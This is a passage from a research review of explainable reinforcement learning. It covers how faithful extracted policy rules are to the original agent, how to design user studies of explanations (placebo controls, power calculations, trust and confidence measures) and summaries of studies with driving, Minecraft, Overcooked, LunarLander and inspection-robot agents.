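| Original agent | – | – | – | 11.08 |

The least faithful rules came closest to the original agent's reward, and the two most faithful sets did worst. The two-level clustering rules improved the strength of the signal and lost reward only through its lower quality. They would suit an operator who wanted to replace the network with something readable, although they lose about 2 per cent of the reward. To predict what the network will do, an operator should prefer the six-level rules, which are right about ten percentage points more often.

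The number of levels may not be the cause. The two-level rules also used medians as thresholds, while the six-level rules used values from decision trees. Terra and colleagues don't report how much the rewards varied between runs, so a gap of less than one point in 20 steps could be partly luck.

Qian and colleagues found the same pattern more strongly in another moon-landing experiment. A decision tree agreed with one agent in 78.0 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of the agent's reward. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability for each action, agreed in only 73.0 per cent of states but earned 198.4 per cent of the agent's reward. The agent was one of the weaker ones in the study, which made it easier to beat. Qian and colleagues treated reward as their main measure and fidelity as secondary.

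Ranking the models by reward makes sense for choosing a replacement for the agent, but not for choosing an explanation of it. A model that earns twice the agent's reward describes a better policy than the one the agent follows. If the agent tends to hover until it runs out of time, its users need to know that, but the logistic regression would have scored lower if it had reproduced the hovering.

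### What a mistake costs

Terra and colleagues attribute the poor results in CartPole and the moon landing to a few wrong actions in critical states. On the grid, we can calculate exactly how much a wrong action lowers the reward by subtracting its Q-value from that of the policy's action in the same square. Description A goes north instead of east from the bottom left square, but both actions have a Q-value of 7, so the mistake doesn't lower the reward. Description B goes east from the bottom middle square, which lowers the reward by 8 − (−11) = 19 points. This accounts for the whole difference between the policy's reward of 7 and B's reward of −12.

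An average over logged states gives these two mistakes the same weight. Critical states also tend to be rare, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out, so a description can be wrong in all of them and still have high fidelity. Reporting agreement separately for the states with the largest gaps between Q-values would reveal these errors, at least where the Q-values are accurate.

Small mistakes also accumulate. If a description pushes the cart slightly too late, the pole tilts further than it would have under the network, and the next decision starts from a state that may not appear in the log. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues try to prevent this by also training on states outside the policy's own path. They group the logged states, so that common situations don't crowd out rare ones, and add small random changes to the centre of each group. They then record the policy's action in each new state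 and use DAgger to add more states.

The same states would make a better test of fidelity, because a competent agent's log contains few situations where anything has gone wrong. In a cart-pole log, the pole is nearly upright most of the time, so a description can score well even if it omits what the agent does when the pole is about to fall.

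## Designing a test of what users understand

Only a study with people can show whether they learned anything from an explanation, and what the study can prove depends largely on its design.

### Choosing what to measure

The test should measure what the explanation is meant to help users do, such as predict the robot's next move, find the cause of a fault or decide which of two versions to install.

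| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Users can anticipate single moves | What the agent is trying to achieve |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Users can diagnose that fault | Whether they can predict normal behaviour |
| Choosing the better agent | Users can judge overall competence | What either agent would do in a given state |
| Debugging | Users can repair the agent | Repairs found by trial and error |
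| Joint performance | The person and agent work well together | Users who simply obey a good agent |
| Trust | Users are willing to rely on the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Satisfaction | Users like the explanation | Whether they learned anything from it |

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to judge explanations by their "actionability", meaning their ability to affect what people do. They point out that users' ratings can shift with how a question is worded and who is asked. They still recommend collecting ratings alongside objective measures, because a user with strong but false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than one who had no explanation.

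Action prediction is easy to score and suits almost any task, but users can predict an action correctly without understanding why the agent takes it. In Gyevnar and Towers' example, a soldier in a grid world moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. Someone who thinks the soldier is just hunting skeletons might also predict "north", and only a question about its goal would reveal the mistake. Asking about goals takes more work because researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Action prediction also can't test an explanation that names the next action, because users would already have the answer.

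Guessing can distort either kind of test. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify the goals of Ms. Pacman agents, those who read a sentence naming the next action recognised the agent that was trying to survive 46.5 per cent of the time. Chance was nominally 25 per cent, but people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, so they would have scored 36 per cent if they had chosen it that often regardless of the agent. People who saw the chart of expected rewards did well on the agent that was trying to lose a life (50.5 per cent), but it was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Researchers should therefore report results for each question and how often people gave each answer.

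A test of whether users can find the cause of a failure needs failures whose causes the researchers already know. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study of this kind. Its 70 participants had to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected, and 37 of them received explanations. The study also measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort. A debugging test would also require users to change something and show that the agent now works.

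Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Towers and colleagues found that users shown the next-action sentence took longer to give correct answers than wrong ones, probably because they were working out which goals the action could serve. A fast answer can mean that the explanation was clear or that the user didn't think about it.

### What to give the control group

Many studies compare people who read an explanation with people who read nothing. The two groups then differ in more than what they know about the agent. One group has also spent longer on each question, and may feel more confident just because the system offered a reason. A better control is a text of the same length that contains no new information, which researchers call a placebic explanation. For the robot on the six squares, the two texts could be:

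- **Explanation:** "The robot goes north from the bottom row and east from the top row."
- **Placebo:** "The robot moves from each square in the way that its training rated best."

The real explanation and the placebo both have 14 words, but the placebo gives participants no new information if they already know that the robot was trained to choose its best move. The placebo has to be true, because a false one would mislead participants and make the real explanation look better than it is.

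Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used both kinds of control. They asked 189 online participants, in three groups of 63, to choose the best ages for fictional people to start claiming a US state pension. Everyone saw the correct ages after each of ten practice cases. One group also got placebo explanations, and another got informative ones. In one case, the placebo said that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while the informative version said that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations.

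| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

In the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its difference from the group with no explanation was not significant (p = 0.073). Participants also earned a bonus that shrank with each year of error, and the informative group earned more than either of the other groups. The placebo and informative groups' satisfaction with the AI assistant was within half a point on a seven-point scale.

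The comparison with the placebo isolates the effect of the explanation's content. It doesn't show whether people are better off with the explanation than without it, because reading the placebo may itself waste their time or distract them. A study that has the resources for three groups should include both a placebo group and a group that gets no explanation.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a chess study by the same researchers, shows how a test without a placebo can mislead. During practice, an assistant recommended moves with an informative explanation ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), a placebo ("This move is the most advantageous") or no explanation. The placebo group had the highest practice scores, significantly above those of the group with no explanation. In the test, where nobody had help, the placebo group's average score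 was 21 per cent lower than in practice, while the informative group's was 2 per cent higher. The rest of the screen also blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which unintentionally let people without explanations move sooner, and the score rewarded speed.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest using a plain description of the agent's next action as the baseline. This works if participants are asked about the agent's goal, but not if they have to predict that action.

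### Separate groups or repeated measures

If separate groups each see one kind of explanation, nothing can carry over from one kind to another, but differences in ability between people add noise. In a repeated-measures design, everyone sees every kind, so each person serves as their own comparison and the study needs fewer people.

The drawback is that people can't unlearn what the first explanation taught them. If someone reads that the grid robot goes north from the bottom row, they will still know it when they reach the placebo. Varying the order spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it, so the difference between them will look smaller than it is. Using a different agent for each explanation avoids most of the problem, as long as the agents are equally hard to predict and each one appears with each explanation for some participants. The order should still vary,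 because fatigue and practice can affect later answers.

Showing each participant several explanations is useful for finding out which they prefer, but someone who has just read a detailed explanation may rate a short one harshly only because of the contrast. If the main question is what people learn, showing each explanation to a separate group is usually safer.

### New situations and suitable participants

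Test questions should use states that the explanation didn't show. Otherwise a participant who remembers "north beside the stairwell" can give the right answer without understanding the policy. The six-square grid is too small for this, because two short phrases cover all four states. A larger grid with several stairwells would let researchers explain some positions and test others. They have to run the policy in each test state to get the correct answer, because the agent may not do what its description implies.

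Test designers also have to decide whether the explanation stays on the screen during the test. If it does, the test measures whether people can use it as a reference, which is appropriate when operators will have a display beside the machine. If it disappears, as in the pension and chess studies, the test measures what people have learned.

A pilot without explanations shows which questions people can already answer. Some decisions in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game were so easy to predict that an explanation could do little to improve people's predictions. The test should include some states in which the obvious guess is wrong and some in which the agent makes a mistake. Researchers should also report results for ordinary states separately, because a test of only surprising states would exaggerate how useful the explanation is day to day.

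Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Online workers and students are suitable for testing explanations of a household robot or for finding confusing wording. But their answers can't show whether a maintenance technician would understand an explanation, because a technician knows the equipment and may have strong expectations about it.

How people are paid affects how hard they try. In a pilot of the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles completed without a mistake, and found that people stopped being careful after their first mistake. They then changed the rules so that each mistake cost 20 per cent of the puzzle's bonus. Towers and colleagues checked at the start that people understood the task, but did not check later that they were still paying attention. They said they would add attention checks next time.

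Researchers should decide in advance whose answers to exclude. The chess study discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took too long or contained too many mistakes. These problems are also signs that someone hasn't understood, so excluding such attempts could hide a failed explanation. The filter removed about the same share from each group, 43 to 44 per cent, which makes a serious bias less likely.

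### How many people

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a placebo can predict what a robot will do, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75 per cent with a real explanation. Each person answers one question. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75, and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, which is the risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The top of the fraction is about 3.41 and the bottom is 0.0225, so each group needs about 152 people, or 304 in total.

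Most of the studies described so far had much smaller groups. With 35 people per group and one answer each, a study would detect this rise only about 27 per cent of the time. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if the explanation raised accuracy from 60 to about 88 per cent. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent with the same chance would take about 1,470 people per group.

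Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but by less than it might seem. Someone who does well on one question will probably do well on the next, so ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. If each person answers m questions, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, the number of people per group becomes

152 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

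| Questions per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| 5 | 31 | 55 | 92 |
| 10 | 16 | 43 | 84 |
| 20 | 8 | 37 | 80 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.2, asking each person ten questions instead of one reduces the number of people needed from 152 to 43, but another ten questions reduce it by only six more. A pilot can give a rough estimate of ρ. The analysis has to account for which answers came from the same person, for example with a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant their own baseline. Treating 430 answers from 43 people as if they came from 430 people would make chance differences look significant.

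A study samples questions as well as participants. If its questions cover only four states, adding participants makes the result for those states more precise but doesn't show whether it holds for others. Towers and colleagues would consider showing each person fewer explanation methods, with ten or twelve questions on each instead of four.

A repeated-measures design also needs fewer participants. If everyone answered one question with the placebo and one with the explanation, about 155 people in total would be enough, even if each person's two answers were unrelated. This assumes that the first condition doesn't affect how people answer in the second.

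Finding no significant difference between two explanations doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the real difference is smaller. Shymanski and colleagues did this for satisfaction in the pension study, with a limit of half a point.

### Reading a rule is not predicting the agent

In the *ReShap* user study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitated a Ms. Pacman agent and asked them to use it to work out actions for four sets of feature values. They recorded the participants' answers, response times and trust in the tree, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output.

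This measures whether people can follow a displayed rule, which matters because they can't use a tree they can't read. But a participant could answer every question correctly without being able to predict the original agent. The tree may disagree with the agent's neural network. Even where they agree, someone watching the game sees a maze and ghosts, not the unnamed features the tree tests.

The size of the first problem depends on the tree's fidelity. Suppose people follow a tree correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the tree gives the agent's action in 78 per cent of states, as one of Qian and colleagues' moon-landing trees did. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, people will predict the agent's action correctly about 0.90 × 0.78 = 70 per cent of the time, plus the few times they misread the tree but happen to pick the agent's action. A study that scored answers only against the tree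 would report 90 per cent.

The published Ms. Pacman tree is also shortened to three levels of tests, while the fidelity scores are for the full tree. A reader who followed the short tree perfectly could still arrive at a different action from the one the full tree gives. The published questions don't fit the published tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first test is on feature 13, so nobody could follow the tree to an answer. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree.

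A second stage, which Qian and colleagues' study leaves out, would show participants new game screens without the tree or the feature values and ask them to predict what the network does. Comparing participants' scores from the two stages would show whether they had trouble reading the rule or applying it to the game.

### Confidence and trust

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a serious problem if an operator has to decide whether an inspection robot has missed a fault. To detect this, researchers should ask for confidence after every answer, because a single rating at the end can't show whether people were more confident when they were right.

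In Towers and colleagues' study, people shown video explanations were right 31 per cent of the time when they said they were unconfident and 60 per cent when they said they were very confident, so their confidence was some indication of their accuracy. With the next-action sentence, the figures were 29 and 21 per cent.

If participants give their confidence as a percentage, a Brier score combines it with accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and always says "90 per cent" scores 0.33, while someone equally accurate who always says "60 per cent" scores 0.24.

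In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on language models that stood in for human readers. In one task, the models had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 35.8 per cent of the time with only the forecast and the basic data, and 39.2 per cent when they also had performance figures, feature importance scores and a written explanation. The improvement was not significant, but their confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 out of 5. Most of that increase came from the extra numbers, which raised confidence to 3.81 without any written explanation.

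That comparison is worth copying in a study with people, because both conditions contained the same numbers and only one had the text. The result doesn't prove that the text was useless, since the odds ratio for a correct answer with the text was 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 1.48, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Another problem with trust ratings is that many studies treat a higher score as a better result. The top score on Qian and colleagues' scale means that the participant would "fully rely on this model's decisions", which is good only if the decisions are good enough to rely on. Participants also rated the tree, not the original agent, so their ratings don't show whether people would be right to trust the agent.

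Suppose a robot's advice is right in eight cases out of ten. One user always follows it and makes two mistakes. Another follows it only when it is right and makes none. The first user would probably report more trust, but the second understands the robot better. A study can tell them apart by including cases in which the advice is wrong and reporting separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. Without such cases, it can't distinguish blind trust from justified trust.

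### Rating a message and acting on it

Users can prefer explanations that help them less, so researchers need to measure both how users rate each explanation and how much it helps them. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) did this with messages about how to find treasure in a dungeon. The messages were written by people and described routes rather than a machine's policy, but the same design would work for policies.

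The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose the most favourable outcome afterwards. The study then had five steps:

1. Fifty people looked at 24 complete maps and wrote a message for each one, to help a partner who could see only the nearby squares. This produced 1,200 messages.
2. A language model turned each message into instructions for a simulated player. The message's score depended on how often the player reached the treasure, how long its path was, and how often it had to go back and reinterpret the message. The researchers used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map.
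3. Another 50 people saw the maps and rated how helpful these 72 messages were.
4. A further 50 looked for the treasure without any message.
5. A final 150 looked for it with one message per map. Each person received equal numbers of good, medium and bad messages.

People who had a message took 7.7 fewer steps on average than those who had none. Each improvement in message quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened the path by another 3.7 steps and raised the helpfulness rating by about 18 points. The ratings rose consistently with quality, but the number of steps saved varied from map to map, so a high rating was a less reliable guide to how much a particular message would help.

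The comparison between good and bad messages is stronger than the comparison between messages and no messages, because everyone had something to read and each person received both kinds. The people without messages took part in a separate experiment, and nobody received a placebo. Learning could also have carried over between maps, because the 24 maps formed 12 nearly identical pairs.

Ratings and results agreed on the value of guidance, meaning directions or advice on what to do. People took an average of 25.1 steps with messages that included guidance and 33.8 with those that didn't. Raters gave 62.5 points to messages that contained only guidance and 25.0 to those that only described where the treasure was. Messages with both scored 64.2, not significantly higher than guidance alone.

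Ratings worked better here than in the pension and chess studies, probably because the raters could see the whole map and check each message against it. People who work with a robot can't see its whole policy, so a version of this study for policies would need raters who know only what users know. One group would rate descriptions of the robot's behaviour, and another would use the same descriptions to predict its moves in new situations.

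## User tests in driving and live teamwork

An explanation may be harder to use when the robot's situation keeps changing, or when users have their own task to do while they read. These difficulties are separate, since a passenger can watch a car in continuous motion without having to act, and a player in a grid game can be under constant time pressure.

### Four descriptions of one car

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024), Tambwekar and Gombolay tested descriptions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Its policy was a decision tree with three levels of tests, which came from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified for earlier research. Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

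- a diagram of the tree
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- modified text, with simpler wording and indented lines
- a program made of if-else statements

All four formats contained the whole policy, so they were equally faithful. This makes the comparison fairer than Mishra and colleagues' test of pictures against text, where the text contained much more information.

The 231 participants, all online workers, first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy produced both videos. Participants then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation, then filled in a questionnaire about usability and trust.

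The main score combined accuracy with confidence:

S = Σ c₂x₂ − Σ c₁x₁

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the explanation, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.6, then correctly with 0.8, would gain 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

| Measure | Significant differences | p |
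|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the explanation, out of 4 | Tree 1.26 above modified text | < 0.001 |
| | Tree 1.14 above basic text | < 0.01 |
| Score S | Tree 2.52 above modified text | < 0.001 |
| | Program 1.41 above modified text | < 0.05 |
| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above program | < 0.001 |
| | Modified text above tree | < 0.05 |
| Ease of use | Program below the other three | < 0.001 |
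| Intention to use | Modified text above program | < 0.05 |
| Trust | None | – |

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found language more usable but predicted the car's behavior better from a tree. The tree's advantage in prediction was large, at more than one question in four. The usability finding is narrower than it sounds, because only the modified text beat the tree, and only on perceived usefulness. The paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text.

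Compared with modified text, trees and programs raised prediction scores less for people inexperienced in computing than for experienced people. The estimated differences were 2.16 points for trees (p < 0.001) and 1.44 for programs (p < 0.05). More experienced people also gave text less of an advantage over programs in their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude to the agent.

The paper doesn't explain how its model coded experience, which matters when choosing a format. If the tree's advantage of 2.52 points applies to experienced people, its advantage for inexperienced people is only 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), an earlier report of the study, states that people with little experience predicted better with modified text than with the tree. Only 46 of the 231 participants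 reported any computing experience, so the tree may not have been the best format for most participants.

People who had seen a video of the car crashing had a worse attitude towards the car than those who had seen it succeed (p < 0.05), even though both videos showed the same policy. They did not rate it as significantly less useful or harder to use, and they predicted its actions about as well. An initial test suggested seeing the crash also reduced trust, but the data didn't meet that test's assumptions, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion about trust.

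Nobody answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so the benefit of having one can't be separated from the benefit of practice. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats. People predicted continuous motion better with a tree than with text, but they could rewatch the first video whenever they liked and never had to steer, so the result may not hold in traffic.

### Deciding whether to follow a car's advice

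In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), thirty participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with the important areas highlighted. About 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a clue that participants had learned to look for, such as a mention of the weather.

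People preferred sentences to both other formats, and accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures (p = 0.002). Trees took the longest to read, but people who made a mistake with a tree were less likely to make another on the next decision than people using either other format. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. If so, trees would be useful during training, when people have time to read them.

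A second study, with 60 people, tested software that chose the explanation format for each user. Users accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes when the software considered only what they said they liked than when it also considered their mistakes. The version that considered both did not differ significantly from using sentences every time.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and the correct directions came from a route planner. The study therefore tested how people read each format and spot a suspicious detail in it, and provides little evidence about whether they can understand a learned policy.

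### Watching a robot and working with one

The clearest sign that time pressure matters comes from two Minecraft experiments in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022). A person and a robot had to build a house together. The robot gathered and crafted materials. The person did all the building and could also gather materials. Both moved continuously through the game world. The researchers designed the robot's policy by hand, using small decision trees.

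In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games. Every two minutes, the recording stopped for questions about what was happening, how the robot made decisions, and what it would do next. Each person saw three versions: one with no explanation, one with a short status message, and one with the decision tree with its active path highlighted.

Explanations did not significantly change how well people knew what was happening, since they could already see both players' screens. Status messages and trees both improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions, but only trees significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do (p < 0.05).

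In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. Each played with all three versions. The researchers had first timed each person building the house alone and used these times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own policy. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved.

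The tree was the best format for people who were only watching, but it gave novices no advantage when they had to build. The two experiments had different participants and measured different things, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. The split between experts and novices was also made after seeing the data, and the groups were small. Still, an explanation that helps people in a prediction test won't necessarily help them do the task.

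Both groups rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. A company relying on these ratings might give its most skilled workers a display that slows them down.

### A kitchen agent that announces its next job

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested status messages with a learned policy. Participants played Overcooked, in which a person and an agent make soup together in a small kitchen. The agent used a design from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). One part, the manager, chooses a subtask such as "place onion in pot", and another chooses the moves that carry it out. A message can therefore report the manager's actual choice without a surrogate.

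In a pilot, constant messages overwhelmed people. The final system sent a message only when it was likely to help, for example when the person was in the agent's way or the agent had switched to a new subtask. Messages were at least six seconds apart, so an 80-second game could have at most about 13.

The 38 participants played four games each. Fourteen saw the messages as text, ten heard them, and fourteen got none.

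| Measure | No messages | Text or audio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 125 | 114 | 0.136 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 9.3 | 0.087 |

Neither difference was significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent, because the group that received them improved about twice as fast. But that group also seems to have started with lower scores. If the team scores are averages over the four games, the fitted trends rise from about 118 to 132 points without messages and from about 100 to 128 with them. The group with messages may have improved faster just because it was catching up, and it was still behind in the last game.

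The missing difference in score is weak evidence that messages don't matter. With groups of 14 and 24, and the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/14 + 1/24) ≈ 0.94

Here d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The standard deviation was about 21 points, so messages would have had to change the score by about 20 points, which is one whole soup per game. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of messages runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. (The paper gives the detectable difference as 0.86. That is about right for a test that looks for an effect in only one direction, but the reported p-value is for both directions.)

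The study also didn't test whether players could predict the agent's next subtask, so we can't tell from the scores whether the messages improved their understanding. Players might have understood the agent better but been unable to act on that understanding in time.

Audio messages did weaken people's bond with the agent as a working partner. On a seven-point scale, the bond averaged 3.23 with audio, 4.26 with text and 4.65 with no messages. The difference between the groups remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003). Scores with audio were significantly lower than with text or no messages, which did not differ significantly from each other.

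Fernandes and Sardinha think that people took the messages as promises. The manager chooses a subtask at every step of the game, so the agent can truthfully announce one subtask and switch to another a moment later. One participant who read the messages noticed that the agent's actions didn't match them. Spoken messages would make such a mismatch harder to miss, whereas some people in the text group overlooked the messages for several games.

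This explanation is plausible but untested. The voice came from each participant's web browser and varied in quality, so an unpleasant voice could also have weakened the bond. Comparing this agent with one that has the same voice but finishes every job it announces would help settle the question.

The participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They scored lower with messages, which is consistent with the losses among Minecraft experts, but the study had too few inexperienced players to show whether messages would have helped that group.

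### Reading the policy between games

Showing people the policy during a break can remove the time pressure. Paleja, Chang and colleagues did this with 50 Overcooked players, in five groups of ten, in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024). Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens. Between games, one group looked at the agent's decision tree, while another group with the same agent did not see the tree.

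Seeing the tree did not significantly improve the team's score. With ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference (d of about 1.25). Participants also had little to learn from the trees, which had only one or two tests after the researchers removed the redundant branches.

A third group could edit the tree. In the larger kitchen, where players could choose whether to cooperate, this group scored significantly higher than the group that only looked at the tree. An explanation may be more useful when people can act on what they learn, although these players also ended up with a different agent.

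People who played with a neural network they couldn't inspect scored significantly higher in both kitchens than those who looked at the tree. The network had also done better in simulation before the study began, averaging 295 points against the tree's 171 in the larger kitchen. If making a policy readable lowers its performance that much, the explanation has to help users a lot to make up the difference.

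In the larger kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more from game to game. This fits the highway study, in which computing experience made trees and programs more useful. Skill at the task seems to have the opposite effect, since the best Minecraft players were slower with explanations. A test should record both kinds of experience, because an experienced machine operator may never have seen a decision tree.

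### Speed and continuous movement

In Overcooked, the player moves one square at a time, as in the slow grid worlds of earlier sections, but the game runs in real time. The highway study used continuous movement but did not run in real time.

| Study | Movement | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Continuous | Watched clips and answered questions |
| Minecraft, first experiment | Continuous | Watched games and answered questions |
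| Minecraft, second experiment | Continuous | Built a house as fast as they could |
| Overcooked with messages | Grid | Cooked while messages arrived |
| Overcooked with trees | Grid | Read the tree between games |

In the first Minecraft experiment, where people only watched, the tree improved their predictions even though the movement was continuous. The highway study can't confirm this because it compared explanation formats only with each other, not with no explanation. When people had to read and act at the same time, the results were mixed or unclear, whether or not the movement was on a grid. Having to act may therefore be a bigger obstacle than continuous movement, but no study has changed one while keeping the other the same. Researchers could do this by asking people to predict the same car's next move, giving one group a deadline and another unlimited time.

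### Few user tests of pole balancing and moon landing

Pole balancing and the moon-landing game LunarLander are standard tasks for testing explanation methods, but few studies have tried the explanations on people. Most of the evidence comes from automatic measures, such as how often extracted rules match the policy.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test in which 15 people were given a decision tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network for balancing a pole on a cart, and worked out what each would do in five sample states. They were faster with the tree and the rules than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. The paper doesn't report how many answers were right. Participants worked from given states instead of watching a moving cart, so the study tested whether they could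 read a policy at their own pace.

In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), people controlled a pole-balancing agent without being given any explanation. They played in 22 pairs, in which one player saw the gates the cart had to pass and the other moved two circles on the screen that influenced the agent. Within 30 minutes, 14 pairs performed well. Of the 22 players who moved the circles, 20 developed a working understanding of how to steer the agent. People can therefore learn a good deal about a fast-moving agent by trying things out, and a future study should check whether an explanation adds anything.

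The most relevant LunarLander study is *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023). Its 105 participants played three scored games, watched a trained agent play, and then played three more. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, the agent's action, the values of the possible actions, or reasons such as "decreases tilt". Some groups saw shortened versions of the reasons, such as only those that mattered most at that moment, or one message combining explanations repeated over several steps.

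Only the group whose explanations had been shortened in both ways improved significantly more than the group with no explanation. It also improved more than the group that saw the full list of reasons. In a similar study with 75 people, the full reasons were enough to improve play in Connect 4, a turn-based board game. The results suggest that explanations of fast control need to be brief and cover more than one action, although the two games differ in more than speed.

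The study measured how well people played, not whether they could predict the agent. Being told that firing the left engine reduces tilt can help a player who has learned nothing about this agent's habits.

Other LunarLander studies have tested different tools with people. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants designed rewards for the agent. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people flew the lander with and without automatic help. Without help, they landed at the goal only 14 per cent of the time. Because most people find the game hard to play, a study of whether they understand the agent should ask them to predict its actions as well as fly.

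## Inspection robots and industrial controllers

The operator of an inspection robot may be far away and have only camera images and sensor readings to rely on. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis on robots for work such as underwater exploration and pipeline inspection, lists three difficulties: nobody supervises the robot directly, the connection carries limited data, and users don't know much about how the robot's software works. These users may, however, know the plant very well.

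The first difficulty remains even with live video. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), an operator with partial camera views has to judge whether the robot has room to move, keep track of the route, find the targets, and work out how each view relates to the robot's body. An explanation takes attention away from these tasks.

An explanation matters most when something goes wrong, because that is when the operator has to act. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a way to measure when operators step in. People supervise a simulated robot exploring a tunnel, and the robot's actions are prerecorded, so everyone sees the same run until they intervene. The measure is the time of each intervention relative to a planned failure. A study of explanations could use it to test whether a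 message makes operators intervene sooner when there is a fault, and less often when there isn't.

### Explaining why an inspection failed

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) tested explanations of failures using videos they made of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. They staged the faults and wrote every explanation by hand, so the study involved no learned policy. They recruited members of the public online and analysed 238 sets of responses.

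Each person saw only one style of explanation. They watched two successful missions to get used to the task, then five failures in random order. After each video they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The examples below all describe the same failure, a low battery, and the results are relative to the control group.

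| Style | Part of the explanation | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (the goal only) | "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B" | – | – |
| Action | "I could not navigate on my planned path to my destination" | No significant difference | Little change |
| Action and history | "Then I slowed to a stop and I could not continue" | No significant difference | Higher |
| Action and circumstances | "I had been working hard previously and was low on power" | Higher | Higher |
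| Action, history and circumstances | "I slowed to a stop because I had been working hard previously" | Higher | Higher |

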